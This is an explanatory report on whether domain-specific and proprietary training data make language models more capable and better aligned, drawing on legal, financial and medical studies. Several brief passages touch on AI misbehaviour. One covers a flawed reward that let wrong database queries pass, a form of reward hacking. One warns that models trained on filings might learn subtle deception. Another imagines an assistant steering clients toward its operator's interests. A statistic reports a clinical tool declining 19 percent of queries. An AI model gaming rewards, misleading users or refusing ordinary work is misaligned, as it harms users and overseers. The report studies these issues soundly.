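# Does specialised training data make AI models more capable and better aligned with human interests?

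## What specialised data is and how it enters a model

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get their abilities from the data developers train them on. Most of that data is a broad mix of web pages, books, computer code and anything else developers can gather in quantity. Training on it produces a general model, which people can use for many kinds of task. The strongest current general models are called frontier models. Specialised data is data about one field, such as law or medicine, data that one organisation controls and others cannot freely use, or both.

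Some companies and researchers argue that specialised data makes a model more capable and better aligned with human interests. Capability is how well a model can do a task at its best. Alignment is how far its behaviour serves what the people concerned want or need. In *Thomson*, a technical report on a model from the publisher Thomson Reuters, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction by tracking what a model can do under good prompting separately from what it does by default. Human interests include what people want and what is good for them, and either can differ from what people say, click or choose.

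### Next-word training

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. In September 2026 Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, wrote for a US federal appeals court that a start-up's use of a publisher's material "was not fair". Suppose a model in training receives that sentence up to "was not" and gives "fair" a probability of 0.2. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that number, about 1.6. At a probability of 0.9 it would have been about 0.1. An algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. Over a text of T tokens, training minimises the average:

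L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The model learns facts and habits of reasoning to the extent that they help it predict the training text, so the choice of text strongly affects what it learns. The formula doesn't measure whether the text is true or useful.

### What the data is about and who controls it

Domain-specific data is about one field, whoever owns it. Proprietary data can be about any subject, but one organisation controls it and others cannot freely use it. People often treat the two as the same.

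The reports that US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission are domain-specific and public. Anyone can download them, and BeanCounter, the business dataset that Chicago Booth's *Specialized Data Could Improve AI* describes, is built from them. A chatbot company's logs are proprietary, because the company controls them, but not domain-specific, because they cover every subject its users raise. An edited database of case law is both domain-specific and proprietary.

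In the Ross case, copyrighted and uncopyrighted text appeared on the same web page. The text of a federal court's opinion is free of copyright because judges write it as part of their official duties. On Westlaw, the Thomson Reuters research service, editors add headnotes (short statements of the points of law in an opinion) and file the opinion under an index of legal topics called the Key Number System. Thomson Reuters holds a registered copyright in those additions. Ross already had about ten million uncopyrighted opinions, but it also wanted the headnotes because they were a convenient way to frame legal questions for training. The court held that taking them for a directly competing product was not fair use.

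Any developer can use public legal text, including the makers of general models. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), an open pretraining dataset, includes 40 million pages of US court decisions from one source and 900,000 cases from another. An experiment in which court opinions improve a model therefore provides little evidence about whether the owner of a legal database has an advantage. To test that, researchers have to isolate the effect of the data that rivals lack.

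### Documents, judgements and records of behaviour

Documents such as filings, opinions, clinical notes and textbooks are the most familiar kind of specialised data. They contain a field's facts, vocabulary and usual forms of argument. People usually write them for purposes other than training AI models.

Expert judgements are assessments of a piece of work by someone with relevant knowledge. They can be labels, as in the roughly 25,000 memos that contractors prepared for Ross. Each memo set out a legal question with four to six passages from court opinions, which the drafters marked as great, good, topical or irrelevant. Judgements can also be preferences, where the expert says which of two answers is better, or scoring rubrics, which list weighted criteria and allow partial credit. Experts are expensive, so developers automate some of this work. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026)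 derived rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents and had a language model do the scoring. Judgements produced this way partly restate what the documents contain.

Records of user behaviour include clicks, purchases, ratings and conversations. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers often collect and analyse user feedback once a system is in use. They do not always train on such records. Thomson Reuters (2026), for example, states that it never uses customer data to train its model. Behavioural records are plentiful and show what people did, but not whether it was good for them. A developer who trains on clicks as a measure of benefit is using a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Medical cost used as a measure of medical need is another example. Documents and expert labels can have the same defect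 if the expert grades something easier to see than the quality of interest.

### The routes into a model

The Ross opinion can serve as a test case, since a developer could use it at every stage.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer starts with random weights and trains the model to predict the next word across an enormous mixed collection of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) publishes the data and settings for each stage of an open model, which was pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens. A court opinion of, say, 15,000 tokens would be about one part in 400 million of that. Training on it would make the model very slightly better at predicting judicial prose. The model might retain the holding if news reports and later cases repeated it, but would probably retain few of the details from one pass through the text. A model whose developer collected its text before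 September 2026 would contain nothing from the opinion.

Few organisations can act at this stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The usual alternative is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and train further.

Continued pretraining is further next-word training of an existing model on new text. Developers tend to call it mid-training when they have curated the text to prepare the model for later stages. *OctoThinker* (2025) notes that the term has no widely accepted definition and reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any intermediate phase with more specialised data than pretraining, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning. Olmo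 3 used 100 billion tokens in this phase, so one court opinion would make up about 59 times as large a share of the mixture as in pretraining. The mixture would also include many related opinions, and perhaps versions of the same opinion rewritten as a summary or a set of questions and answers. The model could gain a working understanding of how courts treat headnotes and fair use, and become more likely to recall Ross by name.

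The danger at this stage is forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities or values when a model trains on new data. Chen and colleagues write that today's large models rarely collapse suddenly and more often lose particular skills slowly, which is harder to detect. Developers guard against forgetting by mixing in general text. *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)* (2026) describes a Chinese legal model whose developers used 200 gigabytes of text. Only 20 percent was legal text, such as statutes, court rulings and contracts, and the other 80 percent was included to preserve general ability.

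Fine-tuning is shorter training on examples of a task or a style of answer. A lawyer might turn the opinion into a question, such as whether a start-up may train its search engine on a publisher's headnotes, and write a good reply. Training then raises the probability of each token in that reply. The model mostly learns form, such as giving the holding first, citing the court, and mentioning that the ruling came on an appeal before final judgment. One such example teaches it little law. Fine-tuning can also make a model forget what it learned earlier, which is why Chen and colleagues left it out as a separate stage.

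In preference training, the model is trained on pairs of answers to the same question, with one marked as better. For example, one fluent account of the Ross decision might say that training AI on copyrighted text is never fair use, while another limits the holding to a direct competitor that used the material for a highly similar purpose. An expert marks the narrower account as better, and training raises its probability relative to the other's. The model becomes somewhat less likely to make a plausible overstatement, which a good example alone might not have taught it to avoid.

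Preference data may not record what people prefer. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), researchers built about 39,000 pairs of legal answers to train a reward model, a model whose scores are used to train another model. About 33,000 of the pairs came from judicial examination data, and the researchers favoured questions with authoritative reference answers. In such pairs, the better answer is the one that matches the answer key. These pairs are useful for teaching a model law, but they contain little information about what a client would want from a lawyer.

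In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers. A person, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A developer could give the model the facts and arguments from the Ross opinion without the outcome, and reward it for predicting that the appeals court would affirm. The developer could instead use a rubric that rewards the model for finding the issues that decided the case, originality and fair use, and reasoning correctly about each. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) compares these two kinds of reward on court cases. One model received 10 points for a correct final order and nothing otherwise, while another received a rubric score for its legal reasoning. The model with the rubric reward predicted the final order more accurately, even though the other had trained on that measure. This is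 one experiment, with a language model as the judge, but it gives a reason to think that an opinion's reasoning is more useful in training than its result.

Retrieval supplies specialised data without changing the model's parameters. The system searches a collection and adds the relevant documents to the model's input along with the user's question. The model would have the exact text of the Ross opinion available to quote on the day the court filed it, but would lose that text as soon as the document was removed from its input. This is convenient for law, where a later court may overturn the decision.

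How much this helps depends on the model. *NitiBench+* (2026) tests models on Thai legal questions from memory, with a search tool, and with the right sections of the statutes supplied. From memory, a group of small Thai models cited the sections the court had relied on for only 2 to 15 percent of sub-questions. Given the search tool, four open-weight models never called it, and the rest scored 0.48 to 1.61 points lower than when they received the sections directly. Even with the sections supplied, no open-weight model fully reached the standard of a good answer, because it still had to apply the statute to the case.

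Commercial products usually combine several ways of giving a model specialised data. When a legal assistant with a licensed database beats a general chatbot, the reason may be that it can consult the database while answering, rather than anything it learned in training. An experiment meant to show the value of training has to give both models the same documents.

### Three meanings of "better aligned"

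People have called three different behaviours "alignment", and each needs its own evidence. Suppose a client asks an AI legal assistant whether to sue a former business partner. The assistant might reply in courteous, measured language. It might correctly predict that the client would prefer a quick settlement to a long lawsuit. It might also recommend the settlement even when a lawsuit would bring more fees to the firm that runs the assistant.

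The standard measure of cleaner language is a toxicity score, a classifier's estimate of how likely people are to find a text abusive or offensive. Scoring thousands of outputs takes little compute, but the score measures only offensiveness, so it can miss a dishonest recommendation that is politely worded.

To test whether a model has become better at predicting what people want, researchers check how often it correctly predicts real people's choices or ratings that it has never seen. This accuracy is a kind of capability, which an assistant could use to serve a client or to sell them something.

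To show that a model acts on what people want, evaluators have to observe what it does, preferably in situations where acting differently would score better or please its operator more. These tests are harder to build than the other two, but they are the most direct tests of alignment as defined above, because a model that speaks well and predicts well may still fail them.

Proponents of specialised data argue that carefully chosen professional text can make models both more capable and more ethically aligned. Chicago Booth reports that the BeanCounter researchers Siyan Wang and Bradford Levy hold this view. Some critics reply that general models improve so quickly that they catch up with specialised ones. Another objection, which applies only to alignment, is that a model may learn what people want and still not act on it.

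## The case that specialised data improves both capability and alignment

Supporters of specialised data make two main arguments that it improves both capability and alignment. The provenance argument is that people who write under legal liability and professional norms produce text that is truer and more civil than most text on the web, and that a model picks up those qualities. The tacit-judgement argument is that experts know more than they can write in a prompt, but a model can learn the rest from how they label examples. Thomson Reuters makes its own version of this case for Thomson. In finance, researchers have published experiments on both arguments.

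### Text written under liability

Chicago Booth introduces the provenance argument by asking whether readers would trust a financial adviser trained partly on Reddit posts and tabloid headlines, as general models are. Daniel Katz, a law professor whose company built a dataset from SEC and court filings, made the same comparison for law, calling the dataset better and more relevant than one "trained on the likes of Reddit" (Legal IT Insider, *273 Ventures launches first large-scale legal dataset for building compliant AI models*).

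Wang and Levy (2024) argue in *BeanCounter* that a model trained to predict the text of company filings should produce fewer falsehoods and less abuse. A company's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify its disclosures. Investors harmed by a false statement can seek redress, and the SEC can take enforcement action. Companies also have a commercial reason to write filings well, because filings are their main way of communicating with investors. However, facts about securities law can't establish how a model will behave. The law also supports the claim about falsehoods better than the claim about abuse, because it punishes misleading investors but leaves tone to professional convention.

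To build BeanCounter, Wang and Levy downloaded the submissions made from 1996 through 2023 to EDGAR, the SEC's public filing system. They removed tables of numbers, standardised forms and documents of under 200 words. This left 159 billion tokens, or 111 billion after they removed near-duplicates. Earlier datasets drew mostly on annual and quarterly reports, and 83 percent of BeanCounter comes from types of filing that those datasets left out. Less than 0.1 percent of it appears in C4, a widely used collection of cleaned web pages. BeanCounter is still small by the standards of general models. The pretraining text for Olmo 3 was about 37 times as large. According to Chicago Booth, Levy suggests that developers of the largest models could use BeanCounter near the end of pretraining, when they switch to higher-quality text.

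Wang and Levy then compared how filings and web pages refer to groups of people. They collected every sentence in the filings that contained a term such as "Asian", "Catholic" or "lesbian", and drew an equal number for each term from C4. A classifier called Perspective gave each sentence a toxicity score between 0 and 1. For the most common terms, the average score was 59 to 89 percent lower in the filings than in C4. *BeanCounter* reports an average of 0.0122 in filings and 0.0529 in C4 for sentences containing "Asian". The C4 averages are also low, all under 0.14, because most web sentences containing these terms are harmless. The highest-scoring sentences in C4 tended to attack a group, while those in filings came from passages on animal breeding, on diseases more common in some populations, or on conduct that a company's ethics policy forbids.

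Part of the gap probably arises because filings use the same words for other purposes. Among filings that mention gender or sex, 68 percent contain "masculine" and 68 percent contain "feminine", compared with 4 and 10 percent of comparable C4 documents. The likely cause is a standard contract clause stating that masculine words include the feminine. The clause is inoffensive, but a model can't learn from it how to talk civilly about women. Wang and Levy acknowledge that some terms have different meanings in business text, and that "Christian" is often a person's name.

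### What a billion tokens of filings did to two small models

In the main experiment, Wang and Levy continued pretraining two existing models, Pythia-1.4B from the non-profit group EleutherAI and Phi-1.5 from Microsoft, each on a further billion tokens from BeanCounter. Both models have about 1.4 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The researchers chose Pythia because it was known to produce toxic text and Phi-1.5 because it produced comparatively little.

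| Measure | Pythia-1.4B, original | Pythia-1.4B, after filings | Phi-1.5, original | Phi-1.5, after filings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in financial agreements (F1) | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Judging the sentiment of financial news (F1) | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Share of completions classed as toxic | 0.0579 | 0.0385 | 0.0224 | 0.0184 |
| Average toxicity score of completions | 0.1297 | 0.1118 | 0.0901 | 0.0887 |
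| Difficult multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro) | 0.1125 | 0.1134 | 0.1700 | 0.1252 |

The finance scores, measured in F1, rose by 0.01 to 0.03. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of correct items that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1. In the first test, the models marked people, organisations and places in sentences from agreements filed with the SEC. In the second, they judged whether a sentence of financial news was good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. Wang and Levy fine-tuned every model on examples of each task before scoring it, so the results measure how useful filings were as preparation for that training. They ran each experiment only once because repeating it would have cost too much, so they can't say how much of a 0.01 difference is chance. The agreements in the first test also come from the same public system as the training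 text, which made that test more likely to show a gain.

Neither test measures truthfulness. A model can label every company name correctly and still invent the company's revenue. Wang and Levy have good reasons to expect filings to be more factual than web pages, but the experiment doesn't show that a model trained on them makes fewer false statements.

To test civility, Wang and Levy gave the models about 99,000 sentence openings that other researchers had taken from web text to provoke toxic replies. They counted a completion as toxic if Perspective scored it at 0.5 or higher. Training on filings reduced the number of toxic completions per 100,000 by about 1,900 for Pythia (33 percent) and about 400 for Phi-1.5 (18 percent). Phi-1.5's average score fell by less than 2 percent, so although fewer of its completions reached the 0.5 threshold, the typical one hardly changed.

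Another test measures whether a model assigns lower probability to harmful statements about a group than to harmless ones. Wang and Levy report results for 13 groups. Scores rose by 6 to 21 percent for Pythia and 3 to 7 percent for Phi-1.5. The exceptions, which an average over all the groups would have hidden, were the categories for Jewish, Latino and Mexican people and for people with physical disabilities.

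The training also made Phi-1.5 worse on most general tests. MMLU-Pro tests reasoning in subjects including mathematics, law and business. Its questions have up to ten possible answers, so a model that guesses scores about 0.1. Phi-1.5 fell from 0.17 to 0.125, losing nearly two-thirds of its margin over guessing. It also did worse on three of four other general tests, while Pythia held steady or improved slightly on most of them. Phi-1.5 improved more than Pythia in finance but lost more elsewhere, a case of forgetting.

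### From less toxic to "more ethically aligned"

In their paper, Wang and Levy conclude only that knowledge of finance improved and output became less toxic, which is a narrower claim than the view Chicago Booth attributes to them. That result is still several steps away from ethical alignment.

Wang and Levy did not train Pythia on a billion tokens of other clean text, such as encyclopedia articles or school textbooks, with the same settings. Their experiment therefore can't show whether toxicity fell because of the legal liability behind filings or simply because the text was clean. Phi-1.5 gives some reason to think clean text is enough. Microsoft trained it largely on synthetic textbook-style text, which carries no such liability, and before it saw any filings it was already less toxic than Pythia was after training on them (0.0224 against 0.0385). The two models differ in other ways,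 so the comparison is only suggestive. The ALEA Institute also reports low toxicity for its *kl3m-003-3.7b Model*, which was trained on legal and regulatory text. These toxicity results don't establish whether clean text reduces bias in general.

Wang and Levy suggest that a model might learn something about conduct from certain passages in company filings. In some, shareholders and executives disagree civilly about sensitive subjects, including one exchange with the chief executive of PepsiCo. Others are ethics policies that describe violations and explain what is wrong with them. Alternatively, a billion tokens of corporate prose might just teach a model to continue any sentence in a corporate style. To test Wang and Levy's explanation, one could remove those passages, repeat the training and see whether the improvement disappears.

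Ethics policies fit the provenance argument poorly, because courts often don't hold companies to them. In 2019 a US appeals court upheld the dismissal of a securities fraud case that investors had brought against the health services company Cigna over its statements on regulatory compliance. The court called the statements in Cigna's code of ethics textbook examples of "puffery" and said that such generic language does not invite reasonable reliance (Simpson Thacher, 2019). It also found that reasonable investors would not rely on the compliance statements in two of Cigna's annual reports, according to Justia's summary of *Singh v. Cigna Corp* (2019). The law is not settled. Lightdale, Shapiro and Nguyen describe later cases in which courts allowed claims over codes of conduct, and a $240 million settlement by Signet Jewelers. Still, companies face a greater threat of lawsuits over specific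 factual claims than over descriptions of their own good behaviour.

Wang and Levy themselves raise the most serious problem, which is that companies want to present a favourable image, and a filing can comply with every rule while being "subtly misleading." They warn that models trained on such text could learn to deceive users in ways that are hard to detect. The dataset has some protection against outright fraud, since Wang and Levy moved text from companies named in SEC enforcement actions into a separate file of 0.3 billion tokens. But this can only catch frauds that the SEC has pursued, and neither this step nor a toxicity score would catch misleading wording that breaks no law.

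The experiment therefore supports the claim of cleaner language but doesn't test conduct, since neither model was asked for advice when honesty would go against its operator's interests. Some developers also use "ethical" to describe how they obtained their text. *The KL3M Data Project* (2025) presents its openly licensed resources as part of a more ethical and legal approach to developing AI. Permission to use a document matters to the person who wrote it, but a model trained on properly licensed text can still mislead its users.

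Any benefit from filings is also available to everyone. Wang and Levy released BeanCounter publicly, and developers of general models were already using the same source. IBM (2023) lists annual and quarterly SEC filings among the training data for its Granite models, and Red Hat describes a second version trained on further EDGAR filings and earnings-call transcripts. BeanCounter's absence from C4 shows that ordinary web crawls miss it, but developers of general models may still have the data. This experiment, like one on court opinions, therefore provides little evidence about the value of owning data.

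A later experiment suggests that a model learns most of what it can from filings fairly quickly. Ponnock (2025), in *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models*, trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 400 million tokens of filings. Both became better at predicting filings they had not seen, but most of the gain came early, and improvement began to slow after about 250 million tokens. Ponnock attributes this to companies repeating the same structure and terminology each year, and presents it as an advantage because adapting a model takes little training. It also means that more of the same text adds less and less. Prediction of Wikipedia text stayed about the same, with no sign of the damage to Phi-1.5, though a stable average can hide the loss of particular skills. Ponnock did not test the models on financial tasks or on safety.

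### Judgement that experts cannot write down

The tacit-judgement argument is that labelled examples can teach a model judgements that experts may be unable to explain. An experienced investor, for example, can look at two headlines and know at once which one matters, but may struggle to state the rule. If so, even a well-written prompt will be incomplete, because it contains only what the investor managed to put into words. Labels record the investor's actual decisions, so with enough of them, training can find the pattern behind those decisions without a stated rule.

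The hedge fund Bridgewater Associates tested this in June 2026 with the AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* gives two *Financial Times* headlines as an example. One reports that Donald Trump insists Greenland is his, and the other reports that US stocks fell sharply after he threatened new tariffs on China. Both combine geopolitics with finance, but Bridgewater's investors count only the second as relevant.

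The researchers built six tasks from investors' daily work:

- deciding whether a financial article is relevant to a senior investment professional
- deciding whether a central bank document signals the direction of interest rates
- deciding whether a research document helps to answer an investor's question
- telling recurring boilerplate reports from those that also contain new analysis, and finding the last page of the new material
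- finding where boilerplate begins in a document
- finding where boilerplate begins in an email

Versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini averaged about 50 percent accuracy when the prompt only stated the task. Bridgewater's experts then wrote fuller instructions and changed how they posed some tasks. A small company's stock market listing, for example, is financial news but doesn't interest an investor who follows whole economies, so the experts replaced a yes-or-no question with three labels: relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant. These changes raised accuracy to the mid-70s, and automatic methods for improving prompts did not raise it further. The best general model reached 78.2 percent, short of the 80 percent that Bridgewater's investors had set as the threshold for trusting a system in their daily work. Hedge Fund Alpha identifies that model as GPT 5.5 in *Bridgewater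 Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI*.

Experts could put much of their judgement into words once they tried, enough for prompting to add about 25 points or more. The case for tacit knowledge therefore depends on the gap that remained after prompting.

To train their own model, the researchers first bought labels from vendors whose staff were not investment experts. Models trained on those labels did poorly, and the researchers found that many of the labels were wrong. Having investors check every label would have been expensive, so the researchers trained a model on the vendors' labels and then had it relabel the same documents. A model usually reproduces the labels it was trained on. When it doesn't, either the example is hard or its label conflicts with the pattern in the rest of the data. Investors reviewed only the documents where the model disagreed with the vendors, and their decisions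 replaced the vendors' labels where the two differed. The researchers used separate documents for the final test.

This method is good at finding scattered mistakes. If an annotator marks one article on tariffs as irrelevant while hundreds of similar articles carry the opposite label, the model's prediction will probably differ from that label. The method is much worse at finding mistakes that the annotators share. Had they wrongly marked every story about Greenland as relevant, the model would have learned to do the same, and no investor would have reviewed those stories. The final dataset therefore mixes expert judgement with labels that the vendors' staff applied consistently, whether right or wrong.

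The researchers trained Qwen3-235B, an open-weight Chinese model, on the corrected data. The trained model agreed with the investors on 84.7 percent of documents, compared with 78.2 percent for the best general model, which means it made 29.8 percent fewer errors. It also cost 13.8 times less to run per task.

### How much of the gain came from the labels

Before training, Qwen scored 44.8 percent. The researchers began with a standard form of reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a question several times and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. If two of four answers are right and each right answer earns 1, the average is 0.5, and training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Training on the labels this way raised accuracy to 73.5 percent, still 4.7 points below the best general model working from a prompt.

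Changes to the recipe supplied the remaining 11 points. The researchers trained on one task at a time in rotation, and adopted a loss function that limits how strongly a single token can push the weights. They also penalised the model for drifting too far from a teacher, which was an earlier version of itself:

r = reward − β × average(log p_student − log p_teacher)

Here p is the probability that each model gives to the tokens of an answer, and β sets the size of the penalty. Every 20 steps, the current model could become the new teacher, but only if its accuracy on validation documents had reached a new high. Removing the rotation, the new loss function or the teacher brought accuracy back down to between 72 and 75 percent. Beating a well-prompted general model therefore took considerable skill in training as well as expert labels.

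A good part of the final lead may also come from tasks where there was little tacit judgement to learn. Three of the six tasks involve finding boilerplate or separating it from new material, which takes knowledge of document layout more than investment sense. On the other three, which test relevance, average F1 was already 0.89 with the plain recipe and rose to 0.93 with the final one, while average accuracy across all six tasks rose by 11 points. If accuracy on the relevance tasks rose by about as much as F1, accuracy on the boilerplate tasks must have risen by about 18 points.

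Bridgewater's version of the study, *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, credits "proprietary investor-taste labels, not merely public financial text." The published comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those labels, because it includes no model trained only on public financial text. The researchers say that training on the uncorrected labels went poorly but give no score for it. They also don't describe putting a large set of labelled examples in a general model's prompt, which would show whether training on the labels is necessary. They don't state how many documents they tested, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* notes that the evaluation was internal and that both companies have a commercial interest in the result.

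*Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, August 2026), a study from Bridgewater and the University of Illinois, compares labels more directly. The researchers worked on turning plain-language questions into database queries. They checked 2,500 examples from a public training set and found errors in more than half of the reference answers. A language model used as a checker was usually right when it reported an error, but it caught only 24.5 percent of the errors that human experts found. The researchers then trained one copy of a Qwen model on the original data and another on the corrected set. The copy trained on the corrected set had 16, 12 and 14 percent higher accuracy on three tests, two of which the researchers had not modified.

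This is good evidence that expert checking improves a model. It is weaker evidence that experts' tacit judgement does, because a database query has a correct answer and an expert can explain why a different answer is wrong. The experts' advantage here was careful work. The result also doesn't show that keeping data secret is valuable, because the original data was public and Zhu and colleagues released the corrected version.

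Zhu and colleagues also found a fault in the standard reward, which counted a query as correct if it returned the right result on one sample database. In a pilot run, 32.8 percent of the rewarded queries were not equivalent to the correct one and could have failed on different data. For example, a query might average the price of individual items when the question asked about whole orders, and pass because every order in the sample contained one item. The researchers used a program that tests for equivalence to reduce the reward for such queries. This is the clearest link between expert knowledge and alignment in Bridgewater's work, because someone who understood the task noticed that training was rewarding the wrong behaviour.

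### Whose judgement the model learns

Accuracy in the document study means agreement with Bridgewater's investors, so a model that dismissed a story that later moved a market would be marked correct if the investors had dismissed it too. This score doesn't measure whether the model's choices led to better investments. The researchers don't report how often two investors agree with each other, so it is unclear how close 84.7 percent is to the best score anyone could expect.

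Agreement with the investors is a reasonable goal for this job because they want a filter that selects what they would have selected. Predicting their choices is almost the same as serving their wishes, so in that limited sense the labels made the model better aligned as well as more capable. But labels can make a model more capable without making it better aligned when the people who provide them are not the people affected by the result. A bank could use the same method to teach a model how its sales staff decide which customers to call, and the model would learn the staff's judgement very well whether or not the calls were good for the customers.

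The investors' labels are private, unlike company filings, so the document study is relevant to the value of owning data. In *AIA Labs*, Bridgewater calls its data and its investors' feedback "irreplaceable" and says no standalone AI laboratory can match them. Another developer could hire experienced investors and collect their labels, but those labels would reflect a different group's judgement. That would matter a lot to Bridgewater, which wants a model that agrees with its own staff, and less to a customer who only wants good financial analysis.

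## The case that general models overtake specialised ones

A customer who only wants good financial analysis may not need specialised training if the next general model will be good enough. Critics of specialised data argue that a company that trains a model on its field's text usually moves ahead of the general models of the day, then loses its lead when a developer with far more computing power releases a new general model. Marginal Revolution's *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026), a blog post about a study in which general models beat medical ones, gives a broader version of this argument as one big reason why the grant programme Emergent Ventures quickly rejects many proposals.

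### Why a specialist's lead might not last

Larger models trained on more text tend to be better at most subjects, including ones their developers didn't target. This argument is best known as the "bitter lesson", after the computer scientist Rich Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods and scale win over time. In Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* (2026), the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi says of medicine that once general models are large enough to take in data from specialist fields, "they often outperform smaller bespoke models."

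Much professional knowledge in medicine, law and finance is already public. A company that continues pretraining a model on public text is often reusing documents from the model's original training data, only in a higher proportion.

A company that trains a specialised model also has to keep up with new general models. Suppose it starts from a general model that answers 70 percent of a field's questions correctly, and specialised training raises that to 78 percent. If the next general model scores 80 percent, the company has lost its lead. It can repeat the training on the new model, but this only helps if the same text still improves a stronger model. If the training adds another eight points, the company can stay ahead for as long as it keeps retraining, but if it adds only one, the critics are right that specialising brings little lasting advantage.

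When a general model beats an older specialised one, it shows that the specialised data helped less than the difference between the two underlying models, not that the data is useless. Most of the published comparisons are of this kind.

### Medical models against general ones

Many of the comparisons come from medicine. *Generalist large language models in a specialized world*, a study of Italian medical exams, describes how, after Google's language model BERT appeared in 2018, researchers believed that models trained on a field's own text would always beat general ones. They built BioBERT, BioGPT, Meditron and many others because of this belief, and several beat the general models of their time.

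Medprompt was an early challenge to this belief. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes it as a set of prompting methods that let a general model match or exceed medically fine-tuned ones on standard benchmarks. The system chose solved examples to suit each question, used reasoning that the model had written itself, and asked each question several times with the options in different orders before combining the answers. None of this changed the model's parameters. The result weakens the case for fine-tuning a model to pass medical exams, although developers could apply the same methods to a specialised model.

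More recently, *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* compared medical and general models. Google's medical model MedGemma-27B frequently ranked second, but the other medical models did no better than several general ones. The paper warns against concluding that medical fine-tuning doesn't work, because the models also differed in age, size and overall ability. It suggests that fine-tuning might still disappoint because developers often use a narrow set of texts, such as journal articles or clinical notes, which don't resemble the questions people ask. The training can also damage general reasoning by making a model forget what it had learned.

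### The *Nature Medicine* study

The most disputed comparison began as a 2025 preprint, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, by Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin. *Nature Medicine* published a much-revised version on 12 June 2026. The researchers tested two products that doctors use to look up clinical questions: OpenEvidence, a free, ad-funded search engine that draws its answers from medical journals, and UpToDate Expert AI, owned by the publisher Wolters Kluwer. In the final version, they compared these with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

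All five systems answered 500 questions from MedQA, which has multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They also answered 500 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, which scores each reply against a rubric based on physicians' opinions. The third test used 100 queries that clinicians at NYU Langone had typed into the hospital's private version of GPT. Twelve US clinicians rated the replies without knowing which system had produced them, with three clinicians scoring each reply from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The researchers added Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, as a baseline.

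| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real clinical queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |

The exam and HealthBench scores are from the published paper, as reported in TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. The clinicians' ratings are from the *Peer Review File* that the journal released with the paper.

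On MedQA, the gap between the weakest general model and the stronger clinical tool is three questions out of 500. In the preprint, a gap three times as large between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenEvidence was well within what chance could produce. Gemini and GPT therefore lead the clinical tools on MedQA, while Claude is roughly tied with the stronger one.

The general models did not improve steadily on this test either, although one might expect them to from the scale argument. Between the preprint and the final version, the researchers replaced all three with newer models. Gemini's score rose from 94.6 to 97.4 percent, but GPT's fell from 96.2 to 94.2 and Claude's from 91.4 to 90.2. Changes this small may be due to chance, and they suggest that MedQA is now too easy to rank strong models reliably.

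The ratings of real queries are better evidence. General models averaged about 0.3 points more than the clinical tools, and all twelve clinicians ranked them higher. The clinicians often disagreed about individual replies, but 89 to 95 percent of their scores were within one point of each other. They flagged replies for harmful content and for invented facts at similar rates for every system. UpToDate declined to answer 19 percent of the queries, while the general models and OpenEvidence declined 1 to 3 percent.

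OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, averaging 2.84, so the researchers concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. Their breakdown of errors, based on notes that clinicians attached to low scores, only partly supports this. OpenEvidence had about as many factual errors as GPT or Claude (four against three each). But clinicians also marked it down 12 times for leaving out safety-critical information, compared with four times each for GPT and Claude. Such an omission could mislead a doctor even if the rest of the reply was well written. Notes were optional, so these counts are only a rough guide.

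### What the peer reviewers objected to

The version first submitted to the journal had no real queries and no human raters. It used OpenAI's benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marked the answers, and OpenAI's GPT-5 came first on both tests. One reviewer called this "epistemic circularity", because a single company had influenced the questions, the marking and the winning model. The reviewer also pointed out that both benchmarks were public, so the general models might have been trained on the answers. The researchers had also queried the clinical tools through a browser but the general models through an API, a direct connection for software. Hidden instructions and length limits in the browser versions could have lowered the clinical tools' scores.

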